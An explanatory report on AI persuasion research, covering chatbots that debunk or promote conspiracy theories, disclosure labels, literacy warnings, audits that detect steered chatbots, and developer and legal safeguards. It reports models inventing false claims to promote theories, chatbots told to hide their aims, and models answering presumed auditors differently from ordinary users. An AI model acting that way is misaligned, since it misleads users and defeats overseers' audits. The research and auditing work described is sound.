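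In a second experiment with 903 people, participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with GPT-5.2 and by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. A single message written for the participant had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. Among those who had leaned towards believing their theory, 23.1% leaned against it after the full conversation, while most became less sure without giving it up.

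Talking with an AI can also weaken beliefs tied to politics and prejudice. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI made them less confident in those claims, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers. Appealing to their values worked no better than giving them information. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who had endorsed such a theory, in which the dialogues substantially reduced belief.

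Facts are harder to supply when an event has only just happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, reported in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Belief in conspiracy theories about the event fell about seven points further after people discussed it with a language model than after they discussed an unrelated topic with one. The conversation about the event also reduced belief more than a list of the known facts did. After the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

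The later effects were mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less inclined to suspect a cover-up of the second attempt two months later. The researchers found no such effect from the Kirk conversations on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church.

### Talking people into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

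| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) | False claims when arguing for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1 |

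For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the difference in effect between arguing for a theory and arguing against it could be due to chance, as expected on the amplification view. Truth had no general advantage among the newer models either. People rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it was promoting a theory, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did nothing to stop it from doing so.

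The effects of arguing for and against a theory differed in other ways. GPT-4o with its safeguards removed moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. Telling the standard model to use only true claims made it about two thirds less effective at promoting theories but roughly as effective at debunking them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory under this instruction, it didn't really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts.

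True claims could still mislead, and checking each one for accuracy would not reveal what was left out. For example, a chatbot used to cast doubt on the Moon landings could truthfully mention that NASA erased original tapes of the first one, but omit that broadcasters had kept copies of the footage.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently from the other models. Researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, but it argued against the theories in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. Someone who thinks AI amplifies existing intentions can say that OpenAI's intentions outweighed the user's. That is reasonable, but the amplification view then depends on whose intentions the model amplifies. A few companies decide that for most people when they train their models, though someone determined to spread a conspiracy theory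 can choose a model that complies more readily.

People were also more careful about what they would share publicly. After the newer models argued against a theory, the share of participants who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the share rose by less than nine points, which could be due to chance. The posts were only an exercise, but the result suggests that a false belief picked up from a chatbot may spread less readily than a correction.

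For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people more sceptical than when they had started. Outside an experiment, a misled person might never hear the correction. Debunking also has a practical disadvantage, because believers have to agree to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them, while someone who already half-believes a theory may enjoy hearing more.

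### Bringing opponents closer

AI can also reduce hostility between people who disagree. In a 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans with opposing views on gun control for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 suggested more considerate wording to one person. The other person thought more highly of the conversation and became more respectful of the opposing side, but didn't change their views on guns.

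In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator that read the opinions of people in small British groups and drafted a statement they might all accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

In these trials, unlike the conspiracy experiments, both sides had agreed to talk and neither team tested an AI that was trying to drive them apart. The results therefore can't show whether AI is better at calming a quarrel than at starting one.

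## Which protections have been tested, and which rules apply?

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do has cut its influence by up to half in recent experiments. Telling them only that it is an AI has made no measurable difference, although that is the disclosure new laws most often require. Outside auditors can detect many changes to a chatbot by asking it the same questions repeatedly, but they can't see how it uses the information it stores about each person.

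### Labelling AI as AI

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an AI wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author. Support for the policy rose by 9.7 points on average, with no clear difference between the groups, although 92% of people who saw a label believed it. The AI label described the AI as an "expert", which may have offset any distrust.

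*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. Others saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it would take and that it was supposed to hide its aim.

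| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, and 30% of those who saw no label falsely remembered seeing one. A label could still help people who can't tell they are talking to an AI, such as someone who thinks she is texting a new boyfriend, but a scammer won't provide one.

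### Warning people about the aim

People who had seen the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it. The researchers can't say whether the aim, the method or the attempt to hide it put people off, because participants saw all three together. This kind of disclosure also depends on the operator revealing its real instructions.

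Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. The warning, which anyone could give, reduced the chatbot's effect on their views by an estimated 48% (uncertainty range 37% to 60%).

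The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. The warning lowered the shift by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, so the reduction would be about a quarter. The two estimates differ because the shift varied greatly between topics and studies, which makes the estimate depend heavily on how the researchers average the results. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this didn't clearly add any protection.

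The warning didn't measurably reduce people's trust in AI in general. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people became better at recognising when to trust a chatbot, because every chatbot in these experiments was trying to persuade them and suspicion was always the right response. A fuller test would also warn people before they talked to an impartial chatbot and check whether they ignored good information.

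### When a warning protects a mistake

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how a warning can do harm. Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds. Some participants had first read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

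| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken view (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Bias against the participant's party | 0.93 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 |

The warnings therefore made a truthful correction 23% to 28% less effective. With no warning, 34% of people abandoned the mistaken view altogether, compared with 22% after the stronger warning. That warning also slightly reduced general trust in AI chatbots. People who read it wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

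A fourth group read a warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts, and should be treated as helpful tools and not as the final word. The warning had no clear effect. Orchinik and Rand also used a general warning, but they told people that a chatbot may have motives. People may discount a chatbot more when they suspect it has a motive than when they think it might make mistakes, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

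Telling people about an AI's aim doesn't always protect them either. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label had no clear effect on shoppers. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) cites research by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues in which warning labels changed how people saw a sycophantic AI, but not how much it influenced them.

More general training in spotting manipulation has been studied for longer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an analysis of 33 experiments in which people saw weakened examples of misleading techniques in advance. They became better at telling reliable from unreliable content without becoming distrustful of everything. But in other studies, people who had learned to recognise emotional manipulation were no better at judging what was true unless someone also reminded them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles, which people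 can judge without having to reply at the same time. Feeling knowledgeable about AI isn't much protection either. In the Harborview experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the AI more.

### How an outsider can catch a steered chatbot

A warning leaves users to protect themselves, but an auditor can look for signs that a company has changed what its chatbot tells everyone. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test for this purpose that needs no access to the company's computers.

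Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot has become friendlier to bus taxes. In May she asks it five questions about local transport, ten times each, because its wording varies even when nothing has changed. She repeats the questions in June. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the gap between the average May answer and the average June answer. It then shuffles the May and June answers to each question thousands of times and measures the gap after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled gaps are as large as the real one, the difference between May and June is unlikely to be due to chance.

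Kröger and Barkett tried this test on four models by adding religious or political slants to their instructions. In some cases, they told the model to let a belief in a conspiracy theory influence its answers without mentioning the belief. Across all the experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where nothing had changed.

An alarm shows only that the answers have changed, and even correcting a typing error in the instructions can set it off. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who followed 100 unrelated topics would expect about five false alarms per round. Someone therefore has to read the answers, and comparing companies can help. If every chatbot starts describing bus taxes differently in the same week, the news has probably changed, but if only one does, its owner should explain why.

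The method also can't detect a slant that was there from the beginning. To find one, an auditor can make matching requests about both sides, such as asking the model to criticise each party's tax plan. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) explains that a biased model may add caveats to one side only, which is hard to notice in a single answer. Auditors also need to start early. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put a fixed set of questions to models throughout the campaign because nobody could have collected the answers afterwards.

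### Different answers for different people

A chatbot may also treat an auditor differently from an ordinary user. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models questions from American opinion surveys. On the most divisive questions, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70% to 77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When asked who was probably asking such questions, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. A standard audit may therefore partly measure how a model answers people it assumes are academics.

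*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 conversations with scripted users, who revealed their politics in small talk before asking a political question. The companies' policies on abortion differed widely. OpenAI's GPT agreed with users on both sides, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and rarely answered anyone else. Grok moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

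Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. The newer one had stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion but still agreed with conservatives. Its average position had barely moved, so an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed the change.

Many chatbots now keep notes about users from months of conversations. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested how such notes affected six models that were given the same search results and asked about the 2026 midterms. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

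Hagar could measure this because he ran the models in open-source software and wrote the notes himself. In a commercial product, outsiders usually can't see or fully control what the chatbot has stored. Suppose a company set its chatbot to slant answers about the bus tax only for people whose stored notes suggested they were undecided. An auditor with a new account would get only fair answers and miss the slanted ones Ruth was getting.

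Auditors can narrow this gap by building up test accounts. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers opened three ChatGPT accounts, gave two of them political personas with memory switched on, and switched memory off for the third. AI could run many more accounts like these. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes test accounts whose AI operators each have an age, a home town and one of nine political outlooks. But a week of invented history is still a poor substitute for a real user's two years. To check what real users receive, an auditor would need volunteers to share their conversations, or a regulator with the power to inspect the company's instructions and records.

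### What developers measure and promise

OpenAI used to assess the risk of persuasion before releasing a model. At the highest risk level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

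OpenAI said it didn't track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework because the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and persuasion doesn't meet the definition. It said it would handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should still track it.

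A test before release can stop a company from launching a dangerously persuasive model, whereas a ban on campaigning applies only to customers and only after the launch. The ban doesn't cover a company that slants its own chatbot or a campaign that uses an open-source model.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, meaning capabilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still includes it. King calls the new threshold exploratory and says the company bases its tests, including those of Gemini 3 Pro, on the experiments with 10,101 people.

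Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists manipulation under misuse, so its provisions on manipulation are aimed at outsiders and not at Google. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

Developers also disagree about political campaigning. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy bans political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive uses and voter targeting. A candidate could therefore use Claude to draft a speech, but not to choose which message to send to each voter.

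Both companies also test their models for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes roughly 500 prompts with varying slant and grades the answers, while Anthropic uses matched pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Both tests use a single question and answer, so they would miss a model that changes its position after learning who the user is.

### What the law covers

Few laws deal with persuasion as such. Most cover one technique, one type of product or one way of reaching people.

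| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm or is likely to | Manipulation with minor consequences |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Chatbots that don't tell people they are AI | Chatbots that admit being AI but hide their aim |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk assessment of the most powerful models | Smaller models, which can also be persuasive |
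| EU political advertising regulation | Political adverts, which must name their sponsor | Chatbot conversations |
| US ruling on AI calls (2024) | AI voices in calls made without consent | Text messages typed by an AI |
| New York and California companion laws | Reminders that a companion is AI, and plans for suicidal users | Flattery, and guilt when an adult says goodbye |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI (2025) | Emotional manipulation and obstacles to leaving | Chatbots that don't simulate a personality or emotional bond |

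Article 5 is the broadest of these. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. To count as banned manipulation, a technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm, so it could reach a chatbot that learned, through careless testing, to exploit people.

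Article 5 applies less clearly to elections. The Act's explanatory text describes significant harm mainly as damage to health or finances, and someone who votes for a bus tax because of a lie may suffer neither. The Act separately classes AI systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, which requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. However, the EU has been moving to postpone those requirements until December 2027.

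Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had finished an experiment in which a label of this kind had no effect. They suggest borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which makes advertisers name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience. A similar rule for chatbots could require a campaign to disclose which side its chatbot is meant to promote and what instructions it was given.

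The code of practice partly fills the gap in OpenAI's framework. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four major risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, so OpenAI has promised European regulators to assess a danger it removed from its own list. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code, but it must still meet the Act's underlying duties in some other way. These duties apply only to the most powerful models, so they won't cover the small open-source models that researchers have made about as persuasive as a leading chatbot.

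In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI voices count as artificial voices under an older law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using an AI voice to call a mobile phone. The ruling followed calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. It doesn't cover typed conversations, which were the main way campaigns used chatbots in the 2026 midterms.

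New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. New York requires reminders every three hours that the companion isn't human, and California requires similar reminders for children. If the British results apply to companions, most adults already know they aren't talking to a person. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that restriction.

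China's draft went further. It required companies to give people an easy way to end a conversation and not to stop them from leaving, which would cover the pleas to stay found in the companion-app audit. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human to take over when a user threatened suicide. But the draft banned content that harms the nation's honour or interests, so it would also give the state more control over what chatbots may discuss.

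These rules will do little to deter scam gangs, whose work is already illegal, and will not easily expose a company that hides its chatbot's aim. Velez and colleagues argue that regulators still have a manageable task, because covert remarks barely changed opinions in their experiment. A company that wanted a large effect would have to persuade people openly, which is easier to notice and regulate.

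### Free speech and useful persuasion

A ban on persuasive chatbots would restrict speech, and political speech has especially strong legal protection in the United States. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI election material on free-speech grounds. American courts have been more willing to accept disclosure requirements. When the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending in 2010, it upheld the requirement that advertisers say who they are.

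Rules against bias carry a further risk: somebody has to decide what counts as neutral, so a government could use such a rule to impose its own slant as well as to catch slanted chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to President Trump's order against "woke AI" in the federal government and to plans to make companies measure political bias before selling AI to it. Publishing the test questions and the chatbots' answers would at least let others check how a government was using the rule.

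Disclosure has drawbacks too. A health service could use a chatbot to persuade people to stop smoking, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosing its aim might weaken the advice and turn people against the service. Their result doesn't show how large that harm would be, because their chatbot argued about policies on which reasonable people disagree. The harm may be smaller when the facts are mostly on one side. In the earlier debunking experiment, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't clearly weaken its effect.

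This makes disclosing the chatbot's aim easier to defend than a ban or a warning that the chatbot belongs to the other party. The smoker still hears the whole case for quitting and knows why the chatbot is making it. The health service may persuade fewer people, but some of those it loses would have listened only because they mistook its campaign for impartial advice.
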